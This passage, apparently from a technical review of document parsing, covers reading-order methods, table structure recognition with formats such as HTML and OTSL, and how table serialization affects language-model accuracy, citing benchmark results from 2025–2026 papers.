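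The correct reading order may depend on a convention that the page doesn't show. Kiessling (2026), in *End-to-End Text Line Detection and Ordering*, trained a model called Orli on 196,691 pages, most of them historical. Given only the page image, Orli finds the lines of text and outputs them in reading order. Kiessling measured how far lines ended up from their correct places, with 0 being perfect. On Finnish court records, which include marginal notes and scans of two facing pages, Orli scored 0.0028, while a simple top-to-bottom, left-to-right rule scored 0.3184.

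On parish records full of tables, Orli scored 0.5372, far worse than the rule's 0.1093. The records had their own convention for the order of the cells, which the model could not infer. After Kiessling trained it on pages from that collection, its score improved to 0.0898. Orli's scores cover only the lines it found, about 80% of those in the parish records, so the comparison with the rule is approximate.

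### Letting the words decide

General language models can judge whether one passage leads to another without being trained on pages labeled with their reading order. In the simplest version, a user gives the model a numbered list of blocks, with their text and coordinates, and asks which block follows which. Wang, Hu and Dahlmeier (2026) tried this in *Rethinking Reading Order* with several models, including GPT-4o, on the forms that Zhang and colleagues had annotated.

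GPT-4o's links matched the experts' poorly, with an F1 score of 30.25 from text and coordinates and 27.47 when it also saw the image. Yet its links helped other models more than the experts' links did. At pairing questions and answers, GeoLayoutLM scored 86.71 with the experts' links and 87.45 with GPT-4o's. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o captures relations across the whole document that the experts' links between neighbours leave out.

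GPT-4o's links still don't form a reading order. The experts drew about 55 links per document, with about one leaving each linked block. GPT-4o, working from text, drew about 43 per document, but an average of six left each block that had any. This suggests that its links start from a few blocks, perhaps headings, and that many others have no successor. Such links can help a model group related blocks, but they don't give a parser the order in which to write them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may follow the experts more closely.

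The method that Hakim and colleagues published in July 2026 does aim for a reading order. It treats every line or block as a point and considers possible links from each one to everything below it or to its right. It scores a link from u to v with two small language models:

```
S(u, v) = log P(v | u) / |v| + 0.2 · log N(u, v)
```

The first term measures how well one model predicts the words of v after reading u, averaged over the |v| tokens in v. A variant also subtracts part of the score that v would get without u, so that a phrase doesn't score well just because it is common. In the second term, N is the probability that v follows u, as estimated by BERT, an older model trained on that task.

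The method must then pick links so that each block has at most one predecessor and one successor. Picking the highest-scoring link first can produce a badly wrong order. The table gives made-up scores for the six-block article as logarithms of probabilities, so a number closer to zero is better.

| From | Best next block | Second best | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | R1 (−1.8) | L2 (−1.9) | 0.1 |
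| L2 | L3 (−1.5) | R1 (−3.0) | 1.5 |
| L3 | R1 (−2.0) | R2 (−4.5) | 2.5 |
| R1 | R2 (−1.6) | R3 (−3.6) | 2.0 |
| R2 | R3 (−1.7) | none | 0 |

Picking links by score accepts L2→L3, R1→R2 and R2→R3, and then L1→R1. That last link prevents L3 from linking to R1 and L1 from linking to L2, so the output is two fragments, L1 R1 R2 R3 and L2 L3.

Hakim and colleagues pick by regret, the gap between a block's best and second-best options. L3 has the largest regret, so it gets R1 first. L1 then takes its second choice, L2, which scores only 0.1 lower, and the full order is L1 L2 L3 R1 R2 R3. On artificial pages with 256 positions, picking by regret found 93.0% of the correct links, compared with 56.0% for picking by score and 90.9% for a plain column-by-column reading.

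The method does best on the kinds of pages that XY-cut handles worst. It got 94.8% of the links right on the four historical pages with surrounding commentary, and 96.9% on the exam papers from OmniDocBench. On newspapers it got 74.2%, well below XY-cut's 96.2%. Over all 140 multi-column pages from OmniDocBench, it averaged 88.0%, compared with 75.3% for XY-cut.

These results come from clean English text. For the historical pages, Hakim and colleagues kept the original layouts but filled them with text from English books, so they did not test the method on OCR errors or other languages. The method is also weak on short fragments, because many continuations look equally likely. It should therefore be a poor choice for ordering table cells, since a language model would give 9 and 19 similar probabilities after "South". It is also slow, averaging 93.5 seconds per page on one graphics processor.

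### What happens when the page is reflected

Reflecting a page is a simple way to check whether a method favors one direction. Hakim and colleagues mirrored two of the historical layouts from left to right and flipped ten from top to bottom, moving the boxes but keeping the text readable. They then worked out the correct order for each new layout. A method that doesn't favor a direction should score about the same before and after.

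The accuracy of Hakim and colleagues' own method changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for XY-cut, 8.7 for LayoutReader using positions only, and 7.5 for LayoutReader-T, which also uses the text. They attribute the change in LayoutReader-T to its training on English pages, which run from left to right.

The explanation is plausible, but this test is weak evidence for it. Both versions of LayoutReader linked only about a fifth of the lines correctly on the original pages, so the changes may be due more to unsuitable input than to how the model handles direction. The test also covered only 12 reflected layouts and no VLM. A similar test on a VLM could help answer the question left open by the experiments on patches and position codes. The tester would mirror the positions of whole blocks without mirroring the letters, then compare the order in which the VLM writes out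 the original and mirrored pages.

### Magazines and newspapers

Dense pages with many articles are hardest for models that work out the reading order as they generate the text. *MosaicDoc* (Chen, Chen and Xue, 2025) is a benchmark built from English and Chinese magazines and newspapers, with about 215 manually checked pages in each of the four groups. It scores the order of lines and the order of paragraphs. The table shows F1 scores for the English pages.

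| Model | Magazines, lines | Magazines, paragraphs | Newspapers, lines | Newspapers, paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 87.9 | 39.1 | 87.9 | 8.3 |
| olmOCR | 81.9 | 20.6 | 33.8 | 9.2 |
| InternVL3 | 72.2 | 17.8 | 63.9 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 65.4 | 21.0 | 50.9 | 8.0 |

Gemini's paragraph scores on the Chinese pages were 40.4 for magazines and 22.3 for newspapers. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can follow lines down a column but fail to connect paragraphs across columns.

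The paragraph scores may exaggerate the problem. On English newspapers, about 75% of the paragraph links in Gemini's output were correct, but these correct links made up only 4.4% of the true links. A model that wrote out every paragraph in a scrambled order would produce many wrong links, not a few mostly correct ones. Gemini also recognised 87.9% of the characters on these pages, so missing text doesn't explain the low share. Some of the loss may therefore come from difficulty matching its paragraphs to the reference. The table's results are from 2025, and all four models have newer successors, so it doesn't show how current models perform.

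*Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Institutional Data Initiative at Harvard's law library and the Boston Public Library processed 1,473,635 scans of newspapers published between 1795 and 1930. VLMs gave inconsistent results on full pages, so they cut each scan into blocks, about 56 on average. They ordered the blocks with a rule rather than with LayoutReader, which would have cost too much at this scale and worked on smaller pieces of text than their blocks.

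Their rule groups the narrow blocks into columns by the position of their centres, assigns wide blocks to a column they overlap, and reads each column from top to bottom, starting on the left. On the six-block page, the left-hand blocks are centred at 52.5 mm and the right-hand blocks at 157.5 mm. The rule finds two columns even when the gaps between the blocks line up, so it avoids XY-cut's mistake.

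Of all the blocks on the 723 test pages, 80.8% were in exactly the right place in the sequence. This measure is strict, because one misplaced block near the start can shift all those after it. The relative order of the blocks was much better, scoring 0.959, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores may be slightly too high, because people prepared the correct answers by fixing the output of an earlier version of the same rule. Cargnelutti and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can't handle very complex or unusual layouts.

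### Choosing a method

The choice depends on what is available as input and on what the next step needs.

| Method | Input | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| XY-cut | Boxes | Clean rectangular columns with nothing across the gaps |
| Grouping by column | Boxes and block types | Very large newspaper collections with fairly regular columns |
| LayoutReader | Word boxes, with or without text | Word-level input like its training pages, or projects with ordered pages to retrain it |
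| Pointer network in a layout model | Regions found by that model | Users of a staged parser that already includes one |
| FocalOrder | Boxes and block labels | Modern English or Chinese pages whose blocks are already reliable |
| Ordering relations | Boxes and text | Forms and tables, when the next program accepts links |
| Links from a general language model | Boxes and text, with or without the image | Hints for answering questions or pairing fields |
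| Scoring and regret | Boxes and clean text | Small batches of English prose with wrapped commentary |
| Orli | Page image | Historical documents, with some ordered pages for unusual conventions |

A collection with mixed layouts may need more than one of these methods, such as a fast rule for regular pages and a slower method for pages the rule can't divide cleanly. Whichever method is used, tables should be set aside before ordering starts, because the best order for the surrounding paragraphs can be the worst for the table's cells.

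### How one column error spread

An error of this kind can spread into published research, as the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" did. Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri of Queensland University of Technology traced the phrase's history in an article for *The Conversation* in April 2025.

Investigators found the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in the digitised text of two papers that *Bacteriological Reviews* published in the 1950s. The papers were set in columns, and the digitisation had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase also appeared in the English abstracts and captions of Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. The investigators attributed this to a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

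To see whether AI models had picked up the phrase, the investigators gave several models passages from the old papers to complete. GPT-3 regularly produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error was still present in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The investigators compared what is known about these models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. They could not confirm this directly, because the archive is enormous and companies reveal little about their training data.

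At the time, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained the phrase. The completion tests show that the models had learned the phrase, but not which of those papers, if any, took it from a model.

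## Recover the table's grid and its merged cells

After a parser locates a table, it must find the grid and work out which positions each merged cell covers. Researchers call this task table structure recognition. For the small sales table, the correct structure is five rows, five columns and three merged cells. The main methods differ in when they identify merged cells and how they handle tables without lines.

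### Ruling lines and white space

Table parsing began with handwritten rules about lines and coordinates, as Xiao, Qu and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Diagnosis to Correction*. These rules work well if the table's author drew every ruling line, because each closed rectangle is then a cell. The software extends every line across the whole table to get the grid, and any rectangle that an extended line cuts through is a merged cell. In the sales table, the line between "Sales" and "Costs" stops below "2024". When the software extends that line upwards, it cuts the "2024" rectangle in two, so that heading covers two columns.

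Many tables have few lines or none, so software has to rely on white space. Suppose the row labels of the sales table occupy the first 30 mm, and the four columns of numbers run from 40 to 50 mm, 60 to 70, 80 to 90 and 100 to 110. "2024" is centred over the first two number columns and runs from 50 to 60 mm, and "2025" is centred over the last two and runs from 90 to 100. These headings fill two of the gaps between columns, so a rule that looks for strips that are blank from top to bottom finds only the gaps at 30–40 mm and 70–80 mm. It therefore finds three columns instead of five and puts North's 10 and 7 in the same cell.

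A looser rule, which accepts a strip that is blank in four rows out of five, finds all four gaps. It can also guess that "2024" covers two columns, because the text lies across the gap between them. This method fails for "Region", which is one line of text in a cell two rows high and so leaves one grid position blank, as an ordinary empty cell would. A year printed flush left above "Sales" would also be misleading, because none of it would reach the "Costs" column. A person settles these cases by meaning, since a year that applied to sales but not to costs would be odd. Lysak, Nassar and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized Table Tokenization for Table Structure Recognition*, argue that tables vary too much in size, style and structure for simple analytical methods, and that accurate extraction now depends on machine learning.

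### Splitting into rows and columns, then merging

Split-and-merge methods train a model to predict the boundaries between rows and between columns, whether or not the page shows a line there. This gives a grid of small cells, and a later step joins the ones that belong together. Hamdi, Tamasna and colleagues (2026) present a fast model of a similar kind in *FastTab*. On the sales table, it would work like this:

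1. Predict the number of rows, columns and header rows, here 5, 5 and 2.
2. Predict what share of the table's width each column takes up, and do the same for the heights of the rows. If the column shares are 0.28, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18, adding them up one by one puts the boundaries at 0, 0.28, 0.46, 0.64, 0.82 and 1.
3. Divide the image features into the resulting 25 regions and condense each region into one vector.
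4. From each vector, predict how many rows and columns the cell that starts there covers. The answer is two rows for "Region", two columns for each year, and one of each for the other cells.

Training scores the last step only at the top-left position of each cell. It ignores the three remaining positions that merged cells cover, which are the right half of each year heading and the lower half of "Region".

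Because the shares are positive and add up to 1, the boundaries are always in order and end at the edge of the table. The model also predicts merged cells only after it has the whole grid, but those predictions depend on the grid being right. If the model wrongly predicts four columns, step 4 can only merge cells within a grid of the wrong shape.

FastTab scored 96.8 out of 100 on PubTabNet, a large set of tables from scientific articles, and 98.2 on FinTabNet, a set from financial reports, using TEDS-S, the version of TEDS that ignores cell text. VAST, a model that generates the table as HTML, scored 97.2 and 98.6. FastTab processed about 45 and 42 tables per second, respectively, and VAST about 1.4, although the two models' speeds were measured under different conditions.

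Developers disagree about how well the split-and-merge method handles untidy tables. *TableSeq* (2026) describes it as more robust on irregular layouts, but warns that errors in the intermediate steps can cause mismatches between the logical structure and the physical coordinates. *TDATR* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) objects that the method assumes unbroken boundaries along each row and column, which misaligned tables don't have. In the *TDATR* tests on iFLYTAB-full, which includes photographed tables and tables without ruling lines, the split-and-merge model SEMv3 still scored 93.46 on TEDS-S, so missing lines alone do not make the method fail.

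### Detecting rows, columns and spanning cells

Object detection, which other vision software uses to find cars or faces, can also find the parts of a table. A detector draws a box around each row, column and merged cell. On the sales table, it should find five rows, five columns and three merged cells. The row and column boxes cross at 25 grid positions, and a rule then joins the positions inside the same merged-cell box.

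The detector doesn't need ruling lines if it has been trained to recognise columns by their alignment. But the boxes it predicts may not fit together. If the box for "2024" reaches halfway into the third column of numbers, a clean-up rule is needed to determine whether the heading covers two columns or three. Lysak and colleagues consider the need for such rules a disadvantage of this approach.

The choice of detector matters a great deal. Hamdi and colleagues list scores on PubTables-1M, a large set of scientific tables, for how well the predicted grid and merged cells match the true ones. The detector DETR scored 98.45 and the older Faster R-CNN 86.16. FastTab scored 98.27.

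Other systems detect individual cells and then work out which ones share a row or column. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *InstructTable* that these systems often do worse on empty cells and on tables without lines. An empty cell contains nothing to detect, and without lines it is unclear where a cell ends. LORE, a model of this type, scored 87.83 on iFLYTAB-full when Qin and colleagues retrained it, nearly six points below SEMv3.

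### Writing HTML from the top left

A vision-language model usually skips the explicit grid and writes the table directly, one token at a time. HTML requires it to finish each row before starting the next, so the output follows raster order over the table's cells. For the sales table, the model has to write these headings in this order:

```
Region (rowspan="2") → 2024 (colspan="2") → 2025 (colspan="2")
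→ Sales → Costs → Sales → Costs
```

The width of the "2024" heading depends on the "Sales" and "Costs" columns beneath it, but the model must write `colspan="2"` before it writes those columns. It can use any part of the image at any time, but it can't go back to correct the number. If it leaves the attribute out, the next heading shifts left, as in the earlier example.

Writing column by column would not remove this problem, because the model would still have to give the width of "2024" before it reached the second column under that heading. Raster order does put the header rows first, and most merged cells are in header rows.

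HTML also makes it hard to keep track of columns. The three kinds of row in the sales table contain three, four and five cells, so the fourth cell in a row is not always in the fourth column. To place a cell, the model has to account for every merged cell to its left and above it. Lysak and colleagues found that on large tables, a model trained to write HTML could lose its alignment with the columns as it moved down. It also produced inconsistent or invalid HTML that was nearly impossible to repair.

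In *StrucTab*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much an early mistake in parsing a table contributes to later ones. After a model parsed each table, they checked its cells in raster order to find the first one with the wrong row, type or span. They corrected only that cell and had the model regenerate the rest of the table. The rate of structural errors after that point fell by 75.25%, and the model's confidence in its output rose.

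This is the best available evidence that early mistakes lead table parsers to make later ones. But some of the drop may come from how the test matches cells. If it matches later cells by their place in the sequence, as it does when searching for the first error, one extra cell can make the correct cells after it look wrong. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of raster order, because a model that wrote in any other fixed order would depend on its earlier output too.

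Li and colleagues found that their starting model, HunyuanOCR, repeated itself endlessly and never closed the table on 94 of 5,000 tables.

### A notation that follows the grid

Lysak and colleagues designed the Optimized Table Structure Language (OTSL) to make the output easier to write and check. It gives every grid position one of four symbols, including the positions that a merged cell covers, and ends each row with a fifth symbol.

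| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | A new cell starts here, with or without text |
| L | This position belongs to the cell on its left |
| U | This position belongs to the cell above |
| X | This position belongs to a cell that extends both from the left and from above |
| NL | The row ends |

The sales table becomes:

```
C C L C L NL
U C C C C NL
C C C C C NL
C C C C C NL
C C C C C NL
```

In the first row, the symbols stand for "Region", "2024", the rest of "2024", "2025" and the rest of "2025". The U below "Region" extends that cell into the second row. The table doesn't need an X, which appears only when a cell covers several rows and several columns. A merged cell two rows high and two columns wide would be written as C L in one row and U X in the next.

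The notation has six rules:

1. The symbol to the left of an L must be an L or a C.
2. The symbol above a U must be a U or a C.
3. An X must have an X or a U on its left and an X or an L above it.
4. The first row may contain only C and L.
5. The first column may contain only C and U.
6. Every row must have the same number of symbols and end with NL.

Each rule depends only on earlier symbols, so a program can check each symbol as soon as the model produces it. If the most likely symbol breaks a rule, the program can try the next most likely until one fits. There is no similarly simple check for an unfinished HTML table.

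OTSL is also shorter than HTML. It encodes the sales table in 30 symbols. HTML needs an opening and a closing tag for each of the table's 22 cells and 5 rows, which makes 54 tokens before counting any spans.

OTSL also lets the model set a cell's height later than HTML does. In HTML, the model must give the height of "Region" in the table's first cell. In OTSL, it can wait until the second row, where it outputs either U or C. It must still set a heading's width early, because the L after "2024" comes before the "Sales" and "Costs" below.

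*MinerU2.5-Pro* writes tables in a form of OTSL, and a program then converts them to HTML. PaddleOCR-VL also uses OTSL, according to Chen and colleagues. *SPRINT* (2025) replaces the symbol C with separate symbols for filled and empty cells, and corrects any predicted sequence that breaks the rules. Converting a valid sequence to HTML loses no information.

### Which errors the rules catch

OTSL's rules require all rows to have the same length. In the earlier example, a parser dropped the span attributes and the headers shifted left, forming rows of three, four and five cells, which would violate rule 6. Two cells also can't occupy the same position, because each position has only one symbol.

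But a sequence can follow every rule and still be wrong, as Lysak and colleagues acknowledge. If the model makes "2024" one column too wide, it writes the first row as C C L L C. This row has five symbols and breaks no rule, but it puts North's 2025 sales of 12 under 2024. If the model instead writes C C C C C, with "2024" and "2025" in the second and third positions and blanks after them, North's 2024 costs of 7 appear under 2025, as they did when the parser lost only the widths of the year headings.

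The rules can't detect a missing row, a column missing from every row, or text in the wrong cell. Enforcing rule 6 can even make a missing column worse, because the first row sets the width for the rest of the table. If the model skips a column there, the program will force every later row into the same wrong width.

One impossible shape slips through as well. Take these two header rows:

```
C C L C L NL        C L L C L NL
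U C C C C NL        U C C C C NL
(correct)           (wrong)
```

In the version on the right, "Region" covers three positions in the first row and one in the second. HTML can't represent this L-shaped cell, even though every symbol follows the six rules as Lysak and colleagues list them. A program that converts the table to HTML has to reject or repair it.

To measure how the notation affects accuracy, Lysak and colleagues trained the same model, TableFormer, to output either HTML or OTSL. The table gives its TEDS scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

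| Data set | Tables | HTML | OTSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubTabNet | No merged cells | 0.969 | 0.965 |
| PubTabNet | Merged cells | 0.927 | 0.934 |
| FinTabNet | No merged cells | 0.917 | 0.955 |
| FinTabNet | Merged cells | 0.922 | 0.961 |
| PubTables-1M | No merged cells | 0.983 | 0.987 |
| PubTables-1M | Merged cells | 0.944 | 0.964 |

OTSL scored higher than HTML on tables with merged cells in all three datasets and took roughly half the time. Its gains on PubTabNet were small and depended on model size. Two of the three smaller versions of the model that Lysak and colleagues tested there scored higher overall with HTML. Tables with merged cells scored lower than those without on PubTabNet and PubTables-1M, but about the same on FinTabNet.

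### Counting rows and listing merged cells first

The 2026 remedies try to teach models about the grid. Li and colleagues built StrucTab, a model with about a billion parameters that first gives the number of rows and columns, then lists the merged cells by their corners, and finally writes the HTML. For the sales table, it would start with "5 rows and 5 columns" and then list three merged cells: (1,1) to (2,1), (1,2) to (1,3), and (1,4) to (1,5). Li and colleagues chose this design after finding that existing models parsed tables better when given the row and column counts or the merged cells as hints.

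The researchers tested each part of the training on TableVerse-5K, their new set of 5,000 real tables, which includes scans, photographs and handwriting. Its tables have 5.10 merged cells on average, compared with 1.34 in OmniDocBench.

| Training | TEDS | TEDS-S |
|---|---|---|
| HTML only | 81.12 | 85.51 |
| HTML, counting and merged cells as separate tasks | 83.24 | 88.61 |
| All three in sequence, in one answer | 84.59 | 90.02 |
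| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 87.81 | 92.74 |

StrucTab uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. One of the rewards is the share of the table's cells that the model gets right before its first structural mistake, so an error in the header removes almost the whole reward, while an error in the last row removes very little. The special rewards account for 1.36 of the 3.22 points gained in this stage. The rest came from ordinary rewards based on TEDS and TEDS-S, which had already raised the score to 86.45.

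Asking for the counts and merged cells first makes the model identify every merged cell even earlier than before, but as a separate question about the grid, without having to write text and tags at the same time. The extra step lengthens the average output by only 7.3%, from 862 to 925 tokens.

StrucTab's gain over HunyuanOCR, the model it started from, depends on the kind of table. StrucTab scored 87.81 to HunyuanOCR's 77.55 on TableVerse-5K, but 95.95 to 95.74 on OmniDocBench. HunyuanOCR was one of three models that drafted the reference answers for TableVerse-5K, which could favour both models slightly, although people corrected the drafts by hand. Li and colleagues say that StrucTab still struggles with very long tables and with irregular ones, such as those with misaligned or partly missing borders. They also question whether HTML, which assumes a regular grid, is the right format for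 such tables.

### Training on instructions and cell positions

InstructTable, by Chen and colleagues, is much smaller, with 69 million parameters. It writes the grid with OTSL's C, L, U and X tokens, and a separate OCR step supplies the text. In one stage of training, it is instructed to find, for example, all empty cells, the cells in certain rows, or the cells merged across several columns. After training, the instruction is always to recognise all cells.

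The instructions raised its TEDS-S score on PubTabNet from 95.91 to 96.84, and adding synthetic tables raised it to 97.51. Chen and colleagues then removed each group of instructions in turn, in a version without the final stage of training. Removing those about merged cells lowered the score from 96.34 to 96.05, while removing those about the whole table, including its number of rows and columns, lowered it to 93.93. The table's overall shape therefore seems to matter more than explicit practice with merged cells, although merged cells make up only a small part of this score.

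With further training on each target data set, InstructTable reached 98.22 on PubTabNet. On MUSTARD, which has 1,428 tables in 13 languages, it scored 95.30. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general model in the comparison, scored 93.65.

On BCDSTab, a set of 900 large synthetic tables, InstructTable scored 75.45 on full TEDS, just above MinerU2.5's 74.07. But Chen and colleagues made BCDSTab with the same generator that produced InstructTable's synthetic training tables. Without those tables in its training, InstructTable scored 72.88, below MinerU2.5, so its lead may come from training on the same generator's output.

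While preparing their data, Chen and colleagues also found a fault in older synthetic tables. If a merged cell spans two rows and the full width of the table, the browser that draws the table can collapse one of those rows to zero height. The image then shows one row fewer than the label. This affected about 2% of one dataset and added more than 20,000 invisible rows. No parser could recover these rows from the image, and a model trained on such examples learns to output rows that aren't there.

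TDATR, by Qin and colleagues, connects each HTML cell to a region of the image. As the model writes the table, a second module averages the model's internal vectors between each cell's opening and closing tags. This module estimates which cells share a row or column, uses these links to improve the averages, and predicts a box for each cell, which it then refines using detailed image features. Training penalises wrong boxes as well as wrong text, so a plausible cell matched to the wrong part of the table still counts as an error. The boxes also make it easier for users to check each value.

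Adding the module raised the TEDS score from 91.88 to 93.52 on iFLYTAB-full and from 94.38 to 94.80 on PubTabNet. The iFLYTAB-full gain may be smaller, because another table in the paper gives 92.50 for what appears to be the same starting model. Nearly all of the improvement came from the simplest version of the module, which only predicts the boxes. The later refinements made the boxes much more accurate but barely changed the HTML.

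Earlier training helped far more than the boxes did. A version of TDATR trained only to write HTML scored 82.63 on iFLYTAB-full. Training it first to read text and to find cells, merged cells, rows and columns raised the score to 92.50. Training first on text alone gave 91.57, and on structure alone 90.44, so learning to read text well also helps a model find the grid.

### Results on difficult tables

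High benchmark scores can hide weaknesses on such tables. Xiao and colleagues ran four parsers on real tables, compared the results with the images by hand, and sorted the recurring problems into five difficult kinds of input and nine types of failure. They built TableParseMap, a set of 916 real tables, and gave each table one label for its main problem. If a structural error also caused text to go missing, they labelled the table's problem as structural.

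MinerU2.5-Pro scored highest of the eight parsers that Xiao and colleagues tested, with a TEDS score of 85.03, but it had scored 93.42 on the tables in OmniDocBench v1.6. The table shows its results in each category.

| Category | Tables | TEDS |
|---|---|---|
| **Difficult inputs** | | |
| Structure that depends on meaning, without complete borders | 52 | 78.12 |
| Irregular structure, such as complex headers or nested tables | 52 | 82.26 |
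| Blurred, distorted or low-quality images | 66 | 84.92 |
| Neighbouring cells that look almost alike | 57 | 86.57 |
| Very large or dense tables | 51 | 86.67 |
| **Structural failures** | | |
| Wrong merged cells | 105 | 80.39 |
| Repeated cells, rows or sections | 46 | 84.69 |
| Missing cells, rows or sections | 52 | 87.10 |
| Content in the wrong row or column | 54 | 87.30 |
| Extra cells or content not in the image | 50 | 89.91 |
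| **Text failures** | | |
| Special symbols | 87 | 84.32 |
| Formulas | 154 | 85.32 |
| Ordinary text and numbers | 36 | 86.13 |
| Line breaks within cells | 54 | 91.37 |

Scores are lowest for tables whose structure a reader has to infer from meaning and for tables with merged-cell errors. Tables in the first group have missing or incomplete borders, and their spacing can mislead. For example, a year that applies to two columns may be printed flush left above only one of them. Merged-cell errors include failing to merge cells that belong together and merging cells that should be separate.

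A larger model doesn't solve all of these problems. Qwen3.5-397B, a general VLM, scored 79.18 on the tables that depend on meaning, only about a point more than MinerU2.5-Pro. It did much better on large tables, scoring 92.26, but scored only 35.45 on the tables labelled for repetition.

Xiao and colleagues chose these tables because parsers had failed on such cases, so 85.03 is not an estimate of everyday accuracy, and the counts do not show how common each failure is. The score is more than eight points lower than on OmniDocBench, so a parser can average well there and still make serious errors on particular kinds of table. The paper's repair method, DEC, raised MinerU2.5-Pro's score to 86.19.

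Ordoumpozanis and Papakostas (November 2026), in *CLEAR*, ran a small test on 30 tables from PubTabNet. The 24 hard tables had merged cells or headers of several rows, and the 6 easy ones had no merged cells. The hard tables were split equally among deep headers, many cells that span rows, many cells that span columns, and large grids. In cell-by-cell scoring, MinerU got 75.4% of the content right in the hard tables and 87.5% in the easy ones.

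The other parser in the test, the small VLM Qwen3.5-4B, failed completely on 9 of the 30 tables when its output was limited to 2,048 tokens, mostly because it reached that limit. Doubling the limit reduced the failures to 3, but the model still merged separate cells and split merged ones. MinerU failed completely on one table.

The 12-point difference between MinerU's two scores fits the idea that merged cells and deep headers are harder to parse. The difference is only a rough figure because there were just six easy tables. If each table counted equally, failing completely on one of them would lower the easy score by up to 17 points.

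## Give the table to a language model

After a parser has recovered the grid, a program usually writes the table out as text and passes it to a language model, which answers questions or picks out values. A line of text has no columns, so the program must choose which cells to put next to each other and how often to repeat the headers. Even a correctly parsed table can lose the link between values and their headers at this step.

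### One table in several forms

Basic Markdown allows a single header row and no merged cells. The small sales table fits if the program joins each year to the heading beneath it:

```
| Region | 2024 Sales | 2024 Costs | 2025 Sales | 2025 Costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| South | 9 | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 23 | 17 |
```

This takes 169 characters, including line breaks. It keeps every value's header path, which is its row label plus all the column headers that apply to it. It drops the merged cells themselves, and the program can join the headers correctly only if the parser got the spans right.

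HTML keeps the merged cells but is more than twice as long, at 368 characters:

```html
<table>
<tr><th rowspan="2">Region</th><th colspan="2">2024</th><th colspan="2">2025</th></tr>
<tr><th>Sales</th><th>Costs</th><th>Sales</th><th>Costs</th></tr>
<tr><th>North</th><td>10</td><td>7</td><td>12</td><td>8</td></tr>
<tr><th>South</th><td>9</td><td>6</td><td>11</td><td>9</td></tr>
<tr><th>Total</th><td>19</td><td>13</td><td>23</td><td>17</td></tr>
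</table>
```

It also leaves the model to work out from the spans that "2025" covers the fourth and fifth columns.

A third form writes one record per value, with its full header path:

```
North, 2024, Sales: 10
North, 2024, Costs: 7
North, 2025, Sales: 12
North, 2025, Costs: 8
South, 2024, Sales: 9
South, 2024, Costs: 6
South, 2025, Sales: 11
South, 2025, Costs: 9
Total, 2024, Sales: 19
Total, 2024, Costs: 13
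Total, 2025, Sales: 23
Total, 2025, Costs: 17
```

The records take 270 characters, and the model doesn't have to count columns. Long headings add a lot to that length because each heading is repeated for every value under it. "Sales" occurs twice in the HTML and six times in the records. If the heading were "Net sales in millions of euros", the two forms would be almost equally long. *Semantic Triplet Restoration* (2026) proposes cell-by-cell records with header paths for layered tables, arguing that HTML and Markdown leave the model to rebuild the grid. JSON, a common data format, usually falls in between, repeating the column name in every row. In *TABQAWORLD* (2026), a study of table question answering, JSON used more tokens than Markdown or LaTeX and was slightly more accurate.

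Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, extend Markdown with markers for merged cells. The marker `<<` continues the cell on the left and `^^` continues the cell above, much as L and U do in OTSL:

```
| Region | 2024 | << | 2025 | << |
```

With the three data rows added, the table takes 180 characters, only 11 more than the plain Markdown.

The program can also give the model a picture of the table instead of text, which keeps the lines, alignment and shading. The number of tokens then depends on the size of the image and on the model. Gemma 3 uses 256 tokens for any image, which is more than the sales table needs in Markdown, but a dense page of numbers would use the same number.

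| Form | Length of the sales table | Merged cells | Where a value's column headers are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown with joined headers | 169 characters | Lost | In the top row |
| LTEM | 180 characters | Kept | In the top rows, with markers |
| One record per value | 270 characters | Lost | Beside the value |
| HTML | 368 characters | Kept | In the top rows, with spans |
| Image | Depends on the model | Visible | Above the value on the page |

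### How much the form matters

These forms mostly differ less in accuracy than in length. Kim and colleagues tested six text formats on five models, using 1,089 synthetic tables and HiTab, a collection of real tables with layered headers. Models answered questions about as accurately from LTEM as from HTML, and they wrote tables best in HTML. The synthetic questions were probably easy, because Kim and colleagues kept only those that two small models had both answered as expected. This filter removed many of the questions on which the formats might have differed.

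*A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) compares Markdown with HTML on financial documents. Markdown used 8% to 17% fewer tokens, and its accuracy ranged from 0.7 points lower to 4.7 points higher, depending on the model and the documents. The reduction in tokens is much smaller than in the sales table, probably because such documents also contain prose, which takes the same number of tokens in either format. The paper's own method compresses tables into images of as few as 64 tokens. For two of the models tested, this method matched or beat Markdown's accuracy with 8% to 35% fewer tokens, but Markdown was more accurate for Qwen3-VL-8B and the Gemma models.

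The better format can also depend on the model. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tests agents that search a large document collection for answers. Of the 11 agents, 7 answered more questions correctly with HTML tables than with Markdown, by a modest margin, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown. The paper suggests that models differ in which formats they saw most in training. Anyone with many tables to process can test a sample in both formats to see which works better.

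### Finding the row and losing the column

*VITAB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can point to the cells that support an answer. It used 200 HiTab tables in each of three formats (Markdown, JSON and images), with numbered rows and lettered columns. Each model received a table, a question and the correct answer, and had to return cell coordinates such as B3. The results table shows averages over four models of about 4 billion parameters each and three prompt styles.

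| Form | Correct row | Correct column | Correct cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 71.6% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Image | 61.0% | 44.2% | 33.9% |
| JSON | 5.9% | 26.2% | 0.9% |

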